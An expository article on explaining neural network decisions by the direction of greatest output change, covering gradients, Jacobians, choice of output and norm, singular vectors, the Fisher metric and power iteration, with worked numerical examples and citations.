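# Finding the direction of greatest output change as an explanation of a neural network

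## What the method looks for

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. This method explains the network's response to a particular input by finding which small change to that input would change the output most. The result is a direction, which specifies how much to alter each number relative to the others. Researchers compute such directions to find out which pixels an image classifier responds to, which parts of a molecule raise its predicted risk of causing mutations, and which words an internal state of a language model promotes. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed this method in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* as a way to explain single decisions of any classifier.

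The *direction of greatest change* is the unit-length move from a given point that changes a chosen output most, to first order. "To first order" means that the calculation approximates the network near that point with the best-fitting linear function.

### A network as a function

A grey-scale image of 16 by 16 pixels reaches a classifier as a vector of 256 numbers. The network passes these numbers through layers of simple units, its neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the result for neuron $i$, its *activation*, as

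$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}a_j + b_i\Big),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score per class, the *logit*, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two logits is small enough to follow by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-3),$$
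$$y_1=2h_1+h_2,\qquad y_2=3h_1-2h_2.$$

The input $(1,2)$ produces the activations $(3,2)$ and the logits 8 and 5, so the network assigns it to the first class.

The pair of activations $(3,2)$ is a point in the network's *latent space*. A slightly different input, $(1.1,2)$, gives the nearby point $(3.1,2.1)$. In a real network this space may have thousands of dimensions. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) explains that pixel distances between images mean little, since a tiny disturbance can alter millions of pixels, but that a trained model often maps images with similar content to nearby points in its latent space.

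There is also some evidence that directions in this space are worth studying, not just individual neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated a single neuron, then those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. The images in each set shared recognisable visual features. The comparison relied on looking at the pictures, so it does not establish that every direction has a meaning, but it weakens the assumption that the single neuron is the natural unit to study.

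For text, the method practically has to work in an internal space, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. In *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, Hechtlinger (2016) therefore took derivatives with respect to the 50 numbers that a film-review classifier used to represent each word, and ranked the words by how steeply the output changed.

### Slopes along one axis and along any other

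The *partial derivative* of an output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes. In the small network, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $y_1$ from 8 to 8.3, so the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 instead raises $y_1$ to 8.4, so the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 4. In linear regression, as Hechtlinger points out, the partial derivative is the variable's coefficient. In a neural network, no single parameter equals the partial derivative, which usually varies with the input values.

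Stacking the partial derivatives of one output gives its *gradient*, here $\nabla y_1=(3,4)$. The gradient is enough to find the slope along any line through the point, not only along the axes. That slope is the *directional derivative*, and for a direction $v$ it equals the dot product of gradient and direction:

$$D_v f(x)=\langle\nabla f(x),v\rangle=\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}v_i .$$

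For $v=(0.8,0.6)$, a vector of length one, the result is $3\times0.8+4\times0.6=4.8$. For $v=(0.8,-0.6)$, the result is zero because the two effects cancel, so the first logit does not change even though both inputs do.

With several outputs there is one gradient for each, and the *Jacobian* is the matrix that holds them as rows. The second logit has gradient $(1,-1)$, so

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4.8\\0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

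One multiplication gives the rates of change of both logits. A step in this direction raises the first logit quickly and barely raises the second.

### The question and its first-order answer

Baehrens and colleagues started from a point $x_0$ and the class $g^*(x_0)$ that an ideal classifier would assign to it. They then looked for the step of length one that most raises the probability of some other class:

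$$\underset{\|\varepsilon\|=1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\Big\{P\big(Y\neq g^*(x_0)\mid X=x_0+\varepsilon\big)-P\big(Y\neq g^*(x_0)\mid X=x_0\big)\Big\}.$$

The method looks for the direction from $x_0$ in which the probability of belonging to a class other than the predicted one increases fastest. The *explanation vector* is the gradient of that probability at $x_0$, with one entry per feature. A large absolute value means that the feature has a strong local effect, and a positive sign means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely.

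For problems with only two classes, they instead took the gradient of the probability of the positive class. For a point in that class, the explanation vector then points further into the class, and reversing it gives the direction that leads out. Interpreting such a vector therefore requires knowing which probability was differentiated.

Why the gradient solves the problem takes three lines. Near the point, a short step of length $\delta$ in direction $v$ changes the output by approximately

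$$f(x_0+\delta v)-f(x_0)\approx\delta\,\langle\nabla f(x_0),v\rangle .$$

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between the vectors, and $v$ has length one, so the slope is $\|\nabla f(x_0)\|\cos\alpha$. The cosine reaches its largest value, 1, when the angle is zero. The best direction is therefore the gradient itself, scaled to unit length:

$$v^*=\frac{\nabla f(x_0)}{\|\nabla f(x_0)\|}.$$

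Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, state the result in this form for a nonzero gradient. The length of the gradient is the slope in the direction of greatest increase, and moving in the opposite direction lowers the output at the same rate.

In the small network, the gradient $(3,4)$ has length 5, and the direction of greatest change is $(0.6,0.8)$. A step of 0.1 in this direction moves the input to $(1.06,2.08)$ and raises the first logit by exactly $0.1\times5=0.5$, to 8.5.

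The agreement is exact only because a network of ReLU neurons consists of flat pieces and the step stayed on one of them. After a step of two units in the opposite direction, the second hidden neuron has dropped to zero. The straight-line forecast for the logit is then $-2$, but the actual value is 0.4. For smooth functions, the forecast's error grows gradually. Scardapane uses the example of $x^2-1.5x$ at $x=0.5$, where a step of 0.01 gives a true value of $-0.5049$ and a linear estimate of $-0.5050$. After a step of 1, the true value is 0 and the estimate is $-1$.

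The formula of Baehrens and colleagues uses a step of length one, but the gradient they compute gives the best direction for a vanishingly small step. For a longer step, the gradient is an approximation, and someone has to check how good it is. Whether one unit is a short step depends on the scale of the features.

### Any mixture of features

The direction can combine all features in any proportion, increasing some and decreasing others. Baehrens and colleagues named this as a main difference from earlier methods, which either changed a single input over some interval while holding the others fixed, or left features out and measured how far the prediction shifted.

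Changing several inputs together can change the output more than a step of the same length in one input. With a step of length 0.1, the small network's first logit rises by 0.3 if the whole step goes into $x_1$, by 0.4 if it goes into $x_2$, and by 0.5 if it follows $(0.6,0.8)$. The advantage grows with the number of inputs. If an image has 10,000 pixels and the output has the same slope with respect to each, spreading a step evenly over all of them changes the output 100 times as much as changing only one pixel by a step of the same length. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels. Someone who varies one pixel at a time could therefore conclude that nothing in the image matters much.

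Baehrens and colleagues also objected that one-at-a-time methods cannot measure how features interact. That is true, but the gradient only partly avoids this problem, because each of its entries is also the slope for a single feature. Take the function $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,2)$, where the gradient is $(2,1)$. Adding 1 to the first input alone raises the product by 2, and adding 1 to the second alone raises it by 1. Doing both raises it by 4. The extra 1 comes from the interaction, which the gradient at that point does not capture. Interactions show up only when one compares gradients at different points, because the slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$ and so changes when $x_2$ does.

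The best mixture also depends on the space in which one takes the step. The gradient of the first logit with respect to the two hidden activations is $(2,1)$, so the best step in activation space changes $h_1$ twice as much as $h_2$. The best step in input space, $(0.6,0.8)$, changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the proportion 1.4 to 2.2, so it changes $h_2$ more. Both answers are correct, and they differ because each is the best among a different set of permitted steps.

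### More of a car, or a car at all

A slope describes how the output would change if the input changed, but people who ask for an explanation often want an account of the output the network has already given. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity describes what would make an image more or less of a car, while attribution explains what makes it a car now by dividing the output value among the input features.

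They show the difference by adding up the scores. A common form of sensitivity analysis gives each feature the square of its partial derivative, and the squares sum to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2=\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

In the small network, the squared components of the gradient sum to $9+16=25$, which measures how steeply the output changes. The 9 and the 16 are shares of this steepness, not of the logit, which is 8.

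The simplest attribution multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its input. For ReLU networks without biases, these products add up to the output. In the small network, they are $3\times1$ for the first input and $4\times2$ for the second, which total 11. This is 3 more than the logit because the second hidden neuron has a bias of $-3$, which belongs to neither input. Real networks usually have biases, and dividing an output fairly among features takes more elaborate rules.

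The two kinds of score can differ completely for the same feature. At the input $(0,2.5)$ the first logit still rises by 3 for each unit of $x_1$, so the sensitivity to $x_1$ is as high as before, but its attribution is zero because $x_1$ is zero. For Montavon and colleagues, a feature is relevant in the attribution sense only if it is present and the model responds to it. A direction of greatest change depends only on the model's response and can consist largely of features the input lacks, so it is a good guide to what would change a decision but an unreliable guide to what supported it.

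### Older and newer uses of the same derivative

Two research traditions use the same calculation. Sensitivity analysis studies how much a model's output varies when its inputs vary, and Baehrens and colleagues described their proposal as close to it. Research on adversarial examples uses the derivative to make a network fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the loss.

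Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought gradient-based explanation to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They reasoned that if a class's score were a linear function of the pixels, each pixel's weight would show its importance. Near any given image, a linear function approximates the real score, and its weights are the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels. They computed these slopes by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers, multiplying derivatives. One pass gives the slope for every pixel. They displayed the result as a *saliency map*, in which each pixel's brightness is the largest absolute slope among its red, green and blue values.

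A pixel whose three slopes are $-0.5$, $0.2$ and $0.1$ appears with brightness 0.5. The map omits the sign and the colour, so it shows where the class score is sensitive but does not give a direction in which to move. The word "saliency" can also be confusing, because Montavon and colleagues use it for the value of the input, whereas in the map it means the size of the slope.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Their boxes missed in 46.4% of the test images, even with five guesses allowed, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained with location labels. The result is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, though it was partly due to a colour-based segmentation step. They added this step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive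 part of an object, and it spread the highlighted region over the rest.

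## Choosing the output and the distance, and computing the direction

Before computing a direction of greatest change, one has to choose which output should change and how to measure the size of a step. Different choices can give very different directions at the same point of the same network. To see how different, take a classifier with two inputs and two logits, whose Jacobian at the point of interest is

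$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first logit responds only to the first input, while the second logit responds to both.

### One logit, a difference of logits, or a probability

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the score of a single class. Doing the same for the second logit gives the gradient $(4,5)$, which has length 6.40, so the direction is $(0.62,0.78)$. A small step in this direction raises the second logit at a rate of 6.40 and the first at a rate of 1.87. Since a classifier picks the class with the highest logit, the rise in the first logit partly offsets the rise in the second.

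To find what would shift the decision, one can instead differentiate $y_2-y_1$. Its gradient is $(4,5)-(3,0)=(1,5)$, which normalizes to the direction $(0.20,0.98)$. The first input contributes little to this direction because it raises both logits by similar amounts.

The probabilities are another option. Most classifiers compute them with the *softmax* function, $p_c=e^{y_c}/\sum_i e^{y_i}$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out its derivative, which gives

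$$\nabla p_c=p_c\Big(\nabla y_c-\sum_i p_i\nabla y_i\Big).$$

The bracket contains the gradient of the class's own logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by the classes' current probabilities. If both classes have probability 0.5, the average gradient is $(3.5,2.5)$ and the gradient of $p_2$ is $(0.25,1.25)$, so the direction is again $(0.20,0.98)$. The probability and the logit difference always give the same direction when there are two classes, but they can give different directions when there are more, because the probability also depends on the logits of the classes left out of the difference.

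The gradient of the log probability, $\nabla\log p_c=\nabla p_c/p_c$, points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability. The usual training loss is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$, so its gradient points in the opposite direction.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a serious objection to using a single logit. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit gains the term $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

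In the example, adding $10x_1$ to both logits changes the second logit's gradient to $(14,5)$ and its direction to $(0.94,0.34)$. The network's predictions and confidence stay the same, but the first input now has most of the weight in the explanation. The gradient of the logit difference is still $(1,5)$.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an image classifier. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to map the regions of an image that matter for a class. The alteration badly distorted the maps based on logits but did not change those based on probabilities.

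Nobody tampers with an ordinary network like this, but training on a softmax loss doesn't fix the common offset either. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce equivalent classifiers with very different logit gradients. Even so, logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this happens because a logit also works as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training penalty that brought this measure closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, though accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Pushing the measure away from the data made the gradients less structured and less useful. If they are right, the gradient of a single logit partly shows what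 makes an image typical of a class, which may not be what separates that class from the others.

The evidence on whether to use logits or probabilities is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably between the two, and that logits gave better localisation. However, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of the chosen class and those of the other classes. The subtraction removes regions that belong to another class, such as a boxer dog in one of the paper's pictures. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but note that the gradients of probabilities tend to vanish when the classifier is nearly certain.

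The safest output for explaining a particular decision is usually the largest logit minus the second largest. Any offset shared by all the logits cancels, and the gradient doesn't shrink just because the predicted probability is close to 1. A single logit is still appropriate when no softmax follows, as in regression or a network that gives independent yes-or-no answers, because a shared offset would then change the predictions.

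### The size of a step

The calculations so far used ordinary Euclidean length. In general, with $g$ for the gradient of the chosen output, the problem is to find

$$\max_v\;\langle g,v\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|\le 1,$$

and the answer depends on the norm.

The *maximum norm* is the largest absolute change in any one input. Limiting it to 1 lets each input change by up to 1 independently of the others, so each term $g_iv_i$ is largest when $v_i$ is 1 or $-1$, whichever matches the sign of $g_i$. The best step is $v=\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which raises the output by $\sum_i|g_i|$. The sign-of-gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is based on this step.

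If the size of a step is instead the sum of the absolute changes, then for a step of fixed size, changing one input more means changing the others less. Then $\langle g,v\rangle\le\max_i|g_i|\sum_i|v_i|$, and the step reaches this bound by changing only the input with the steepest slope.

A fourth possibility takes account of how the inputs vary in real data. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair, and measure the size of a step by $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. Changes that are common in the data then count as small and unusual ones as large. Substituting $v=\Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns this into the Euclidean problem for $w$ with gradient $\Sigma^{1/2}g$, and converting back gives

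$$v^*=\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}}.$$

For the second logit, with gradient $(4,5)$, the four measures lead to these steps:

| Size of a step | Best step of size one | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | $(0.62,\,0.78)$ | 6.40 |
| Largest change in any input | $(1,\,1)$ | 9 |
| Sum of absolute changes | $(0,\,1)$ | 5 |
| Covariance-weighted (variances 1, correlation $-0.9$) | $(-0.22,\,0.63)$ | 2.24 |

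In the last row, the first input goes down, even though raising it alone would raise the logit. In the assumed data, high values of one input nearly always come with low values of the other. Raising both would give a rare combination, which counts as a large step, so the best step raises the second input, which has the steeper slope, and lowers the first.

The rises in the table are not comparable, because a step of size one means something different in each row. The norms can differ greatly for images. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, note that for a vector of Euclidean length one, the sum of the absolute entries can be anything from 1 to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of entries. If the gradient is spread evenly over many pixels, the output can therefore change much more when each pixel may move by a small amount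 than when the same limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole step.

Euclidean length also depends on the units. Suppose we record the first input, a length, in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its values become ten times as large, so the slope per unit becomes a tenth as large. The gradient of the second logit is now $(0.4,5)$ and the direction is $(0.08,1.00)$. The first input used to have nearly as much weight as the second and now seems negligible, although the prediction for every object is the same.

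Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units. The covariance-weighted norm removes it automatically, because a change of units alters $\Sigma$ and $g$ in ways that compensate, so the recommended step describes the same physical change. The problem matters less for pixels, which already share a unit. For a table with age in years and income in dollars, a direction computed from unscaled columns is practically meaningless.

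### A vector of outputs

Sometimes the question concerns all the outputs together. A small step $v$ changes the output vector by about $Jv$, and the squared length of that change is $v^\top J^\top J v$. To maximise it over unit vectors, one sets the derivative of $v^\top J^\top Jv-\lambda(v^\top v-1)$ to zero, which gives

$$J^\top Jv=\lambda v.$$

Any solution is an eigenvector of $J^\top J$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ equals the squared change. The best step is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the *top right singular vector* of $J$. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1=\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, is the rate at which the output vector moves along this direction.

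For the example,

$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The top right singular vector is $(0.71,0.71)$, and its singular value is 6.71. Moving this way changes the logits at rates of 2.12 and 6.36. The opposite vector, $(-0.71,-0.71)$, is an equally good solution, since the length of a change has no sign.

The common-offset problem also applies here. Adding $10x_1$ to both logits changes the top singular vector to $(0.98,0.19)$, even though the probabilities stay the same. The raw logit vector is therefore a questionable choice of output for a classifier.

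It makes more sense when the individual outputs have no meaning of their own. For example, t-SNE places high-dimensional data on a flat map whose axes are arbitrary, so it is natural to ask which features move a point most in any direction on the map. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) answers this using the singular vectors of the map's Jacobian. It then multiplies by each feature's value to get that feature's importance, so the final score is an attribution rather than a pure slope.

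One can also treat a hidden layer as the output, but much of what changes there may not affect the network's final output. In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) construct a classifier with two hidden units, only one of which affects the decision. On the decision boundary, the sensitivity of the whole hidden layer is 1.01, and that of the part that affects the decision is 1. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the whole layer's sensitivity rises to 2.04, while that of the part that affects the decision falls to 0.42.

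The choice of norm also matters for vectors, both for the step and for the change in the outputs. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) defines a general singular vector that allows a different norm for each. In the example, if one limits the sum of the absolute input changes and measures the output change by Euclidean length, it makes no difference which of the two inputs one changes, because the columns of $J$, $(3,4)$ and $(0,5)$, both have length 5.

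Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, describe two further refinements. If the outputs have noise covariance $\Sigma_r$, the matrix $J^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}J$ gives less weight to a change in a noisy output than to the same change in a reliable one. If the squared size of a step $v$ is $v^\top Bv$ for some matrix $B$, the best direction maximises $v^\top Av/v^\top Bv$, where $A$ is the network's sensitivity matrix. The solution satisfies $Av=\lambda Bv$, and setting $B=\Sigma^{-1}$ extends the covariance-weighted norm to vector outputs.

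A top singular vector is only informative if its singular value is clearly larger than the next one. If the two are nearly equal, many other directions change the output almost as much, and a slight change in the input can greatly change the top vector. The example's singular values, 6.71 and 2.24, are well separated. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, proved that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest in very wide networks with random weights, but their result applies to an average over inputs before training. Nayebi and Ganguli examined trained classifiers of handwritten digits while gradually blending one digit into another. In an ordinary network, several singular values rose together as the predicted class switched, so a single vector would have missed part of the network's sensitivity. For this reason,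 it is good practice to report the first few singular values along with the vector.

### Probabilities and the Fisher metric

If what matters is the whole set of class probabilities, one needs a measure of how far apart two sets are. The usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

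Suppose a small step $v$ changes the logits by $a=Jv$. Putting the softmax formula into the divergence between the old and new probabilities gives

$$D=\log\Big(\sum_k p_ke^{a_k}\Big)-\sum_k p_ka_k .$$

For small $a$, the logarithm is approximately the mean of the logit changes plus half their variance, where both the mean and the variance use the current probabilities as weights. The mean cancels, which leaves

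$$D\approx\tfrac12\Big[\sum_kp_ka_k^2-\Big(\sum_kp_ka_k\Big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,v^\top Fv,\qquad F=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J .$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher metric* on the input space, which Nayebi and Ganguli write in this form. The probabilities change only to the extent that the logits change by different amounts. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, so the common-offset problem does not arise.

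Finding the unit step that maximises $v^\top Fv$ is the same calculation as for $J^\top J$. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, prove that the answer is the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. When both classes of the example have probability 0.5,

$$F=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&25\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 6.5 and 0. The top eigenvector is $(0.20,0.98)$, the direction of the logit difference. For a step of length 0.1 the formula predicts a divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.01\times6.5=0.0325$, and if the logits are linear over that distance, the exact value is 0.0322.

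The eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is $(0.98,-0.20)$. A step in that direction raises both logits at a rate of 2.94 and does not change the probabilities. If we measured the change in the raw logit vector instead, the same step would count as a considerable change, at a rate of 4.16.

The top direction of $F$ depends on the class probabilities only when there are three or more classes. Rare classes then have a strong influence, because for small changes $v^\top Fv$ equals $\sum_k(\Delta p_k)^2/p_k$. An increase of 0.0001 in a probability of 0.001, for example, contributes 500 times as much as the same increase in a probability of 0.5. A logit difference may be a better choice for someone who cares only about the two leading classes.

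A network is not always most sensitive at its decision boundaries, so the size of the eigenvalue is not a reliable measure of how close a boundary is. Panahi and colleagues studied this for classes with simple bell-shaped distributions and ideally trained classifiers. For two classes, the direction of greatest change is at right angles to the boundary whether one uses the logit or the probability. The sensitivity of the probability peaks at the boundary, but the logit of a network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss is equally sensitive everywhere. For three classes, even the sensitivity of the probabilities can have a local minimum at the boundary, which happens when the two tied classes each have a probability between one third and about 0.38. The direction still points straight across the boundary in this case.

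### Computing the direction

One backward pass computes the gradient of a single output number. More generally, a backward pass computes $J^\top w$ for any list of weights $w$ on the outputs. The weights $(0,1)$ give the gradient of the second logit, and $(-1,1)$ give $(1,5)$, the gradient of the second logit minus the first. A forward version of the same technique computes $Jv$, the effect of one input step on all the outputs. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) explains that one backward product can extract a row of the Jacobian and one forward product can extract a column. Unlike the forward version, the backward pass has to store the activations of every layer.

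A vector output would seem to require the full Jacobian, which can be far too large. Khrulkov and Oseledets worked with an early layer of VGG19 and 64 images at once, and estimated that the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. Fortunately, finding the top singular vector requires only products with $J$ and $J^\top$. The method is *power iteration*:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{J^\top(Jv)}{\|J^\top(Jv)\|}.$$

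Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular vector by the square of its singular value, so $v$ gradually turns toward the singular vector with the largest value. In the example, starting from $(1,0)$ gives a forward product of $(3,4)$ and a backward product of $(25,20)$, which scales to $(0.78,0.62)$. The next two rounds give $(0.716,0.698)$ and $(0.708,0.706)$. Each round shrinks the part along the second singular vector by a factor of $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2=1/9$ relative to the part along the first. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. The method fails if the starting vector is at right angles to the answer, as $(1,-1)$ is here, so programs start from a random vector.

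In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026), the estimated singular value settled within ten rounds in 98.6% of 1,100 cases. However, a settled singular value doesn't guarantee an accurate vector. After one round of the example, the estimate is 6.67, about half a percent too low, but the vector is more than six degrees off. An explanation depends on the vector, so it is safer to compare successive vectors or the results from different random starts.

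For the Fisher metric, each round has one additional step. After computing the logit changes $a=Jv$, we subtract their probability-weighted mean from each and multiply each result by its class's probability, before multiplying by $J^\top$. In the example, starting from $(0,1)$ gives $a=(0,5)$, then $(-1.25,1.25)$, and finally $(1.25,6.25)$. This vector already points in the right direction because $F$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

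To get several directions at once, one can iterate on a set of vectors and keep them at right angles to each other. *JIVE* (2026) uses this *block* version to make the samples of an image generator more diverse. It also replaces the forward product with a *finite difference*, $Jw\approx[F(x+\epsilon w)-F(x)]/\epsilon$, where $F$ is now the generator, which takes two ordinary evaluations of the network.

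Finite differences can also replace gradients when someone can run a model but not differentiate it. Nudging each input in turn takes one evaluation per input, plus one at the starting point. That is fine for a table with 20 columns but very slow for an image with 150,000 values. If the nudge is too small, rounding errors spoil the result, and if it is too large, the function's curvature does.

Some methods cannot be evaluated at new points. The t-SNE algorithm, for example, has no formula for placing an additional point on a finished map. Meneses and colleagues instead fit a linear function to a point's neighbours with weighted least squares and use its coefficients as the Jacobian. The result is accurate only to the extent that the map is smooth around that point.

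If a classifier outputs only a label, its output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so differentiating it gives no useful direction. Baehrens and colleagues instead differentiated a smooth imitation of the classifier. They built the imitation by estimating the density of each predicted class around every point, and adjusted the amount of smoothing until it agreed with the original as often as possible. They applied this to a nearest-neighbour classifier that separates the iris species *versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. The explanation vectors of both other species pointed towards *versicolor*, but for opposite reasons, since *setosa* has smaller petals and *virginica* has larger ones. Such a vector explains the imitation, which may differ from the original, especially when there are many inputs.

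### Zero gradients and longer steps

A gradient of zero gives no direction. The gradient of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current output is always zero at the starting point, because the divergence is zero there and cannot be lower anywhere else. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, where they wanted to find the small step that most changes a classifier's probabilities and train the classifier to resist it.

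The solution is to use the next term of the approximation. Where the gradient is zero,

$$f(x_0+\delta v)-f(x_0)\approx\tfrac12\delta^2\,v^\top Hv,$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. The leading eigenvector of $H$ gives the best direction. For the divergence, the Hessian at the starting point is the Fisher metric, so the result is the same direction as before.

Miyato and colleagues avoided computing $H$ by moving a millionth of a unit along a random direction $d$ and computing the gradient of the divergence there. Since the gradient at the starting point is zero, the new gradient is proportional to $Hd$, so this is one round of power iteration. One round was enough for good results in training. This result does not carry over to explanations, because someone who reads the vector feature by feature needs a more accurate direction than training does.

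The Hessians of other outputs can have eigenvalues of both signs. At the origin, the function $x_1^2-4x_2^2$ has a gradient of zero. It rises fastest along the first axis, but it changes fastest along the second, where it falls. One therefore has to decide whether to look for the largest eigenvalue, the most negative one, or the one with the greatest absolute value. In a ReLU network, a logit is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and a logit with zero gradient gives no second-order direction either. Srinivas and Fleuret's training method needed second derivatives, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation.

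The approximation gives the same change for a step along an eigenvector and a step in the opposite direction, but the actual changes can differ. Suppose the example's classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the logits are linear. A step of length 0.2 along $(0.20,0.98)$, towards the less likely class, gives a divergence of 0.061, and the opposite step gives 0.036. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) therefore recommends computing the divergence for both signs and keeping the larger. Tron and colleagues choose the sign that lowers the probability of the original class more.

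For a longer step, one can check the forecast from the slope by taking the step and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. If they differ substantially, one can recompute the gradient at the end of the step, use it as the new direction from the original point, and repeat:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{\nabla f(x_0+\epsilon v)}{\|\nabla f(x_0+\epsilon v)\|}.$$

If the iteration converges, the gradient at the end point is parallel to the step. The best step of that length must also meet this condition, unless the gradient at its end point is zero. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$, the initial gradient gives the direction $(0.89,0.45)$, and a step of length one raises the product by 2.64. The iteration converges to $(0.82,0.58)$, which raises it by 2.68. The increase forecast from the initial slope was well off, at 2.24, but the initial direction was nearly as good as the best one. An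 inaccurate forecast is therefore a reason to check the direction, though the direction may still be good.

Tron and colleagues applied a similar idea to handwritten digits. They moved part of the permitted length along the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric, recomputed the metric at the new point, and moved the remaining length along the new top eigenvector. At every total length they tried, these two steps changed the predicted class more often than a single step of the same length.

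Repeated search doesn't always succeed. Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks whose outputs are almost flat except for sharp transitions between classes. They usually needed fewer than ten gradient steps to make an ordinary network misclassify a digit, but in some cases they couldn't fool a flat network even after 30 million steps. A method that also used approximate second derivatives failed in most cases. A failed search doesn't prove that no such step exists, because slopes in a flat region give the algorithm little information about which way to move.

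### Do people notice the same changes?

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) used these directions to test how closely image models resemble human vision. For a given photograph, it computed the change that a model responds to most and the one it responds to least, then measured how easily people could see each.

They assumed that a model's responses carry random noise of equal strength, which makes the Fisher matrix $J^\top J$. The two changes, or *eigen-distortions*, are its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They found the top eigenvector by power iteration, then subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the matrix's diagonal and ran the iteration again to find the bottom one. The theory predicts that the amount of a distortion people need to notice it is inversely proportional to its singular value. If the worked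 example were a model of vision, people would need three times as much of the distortion $(0.71,-0.71)$ as of $(0.71,0.71)$, because their singular values are 2.24 and 6.71.

The experiment used six photographs. In each trial, participants saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The researchers varied each distortion's strength across 120 trials to find the level at which participants were right 75% of the time. The more a model resembles human vision, the larger the gap should be between the thresholds for the distortions it predicts to be least and most noticeable.

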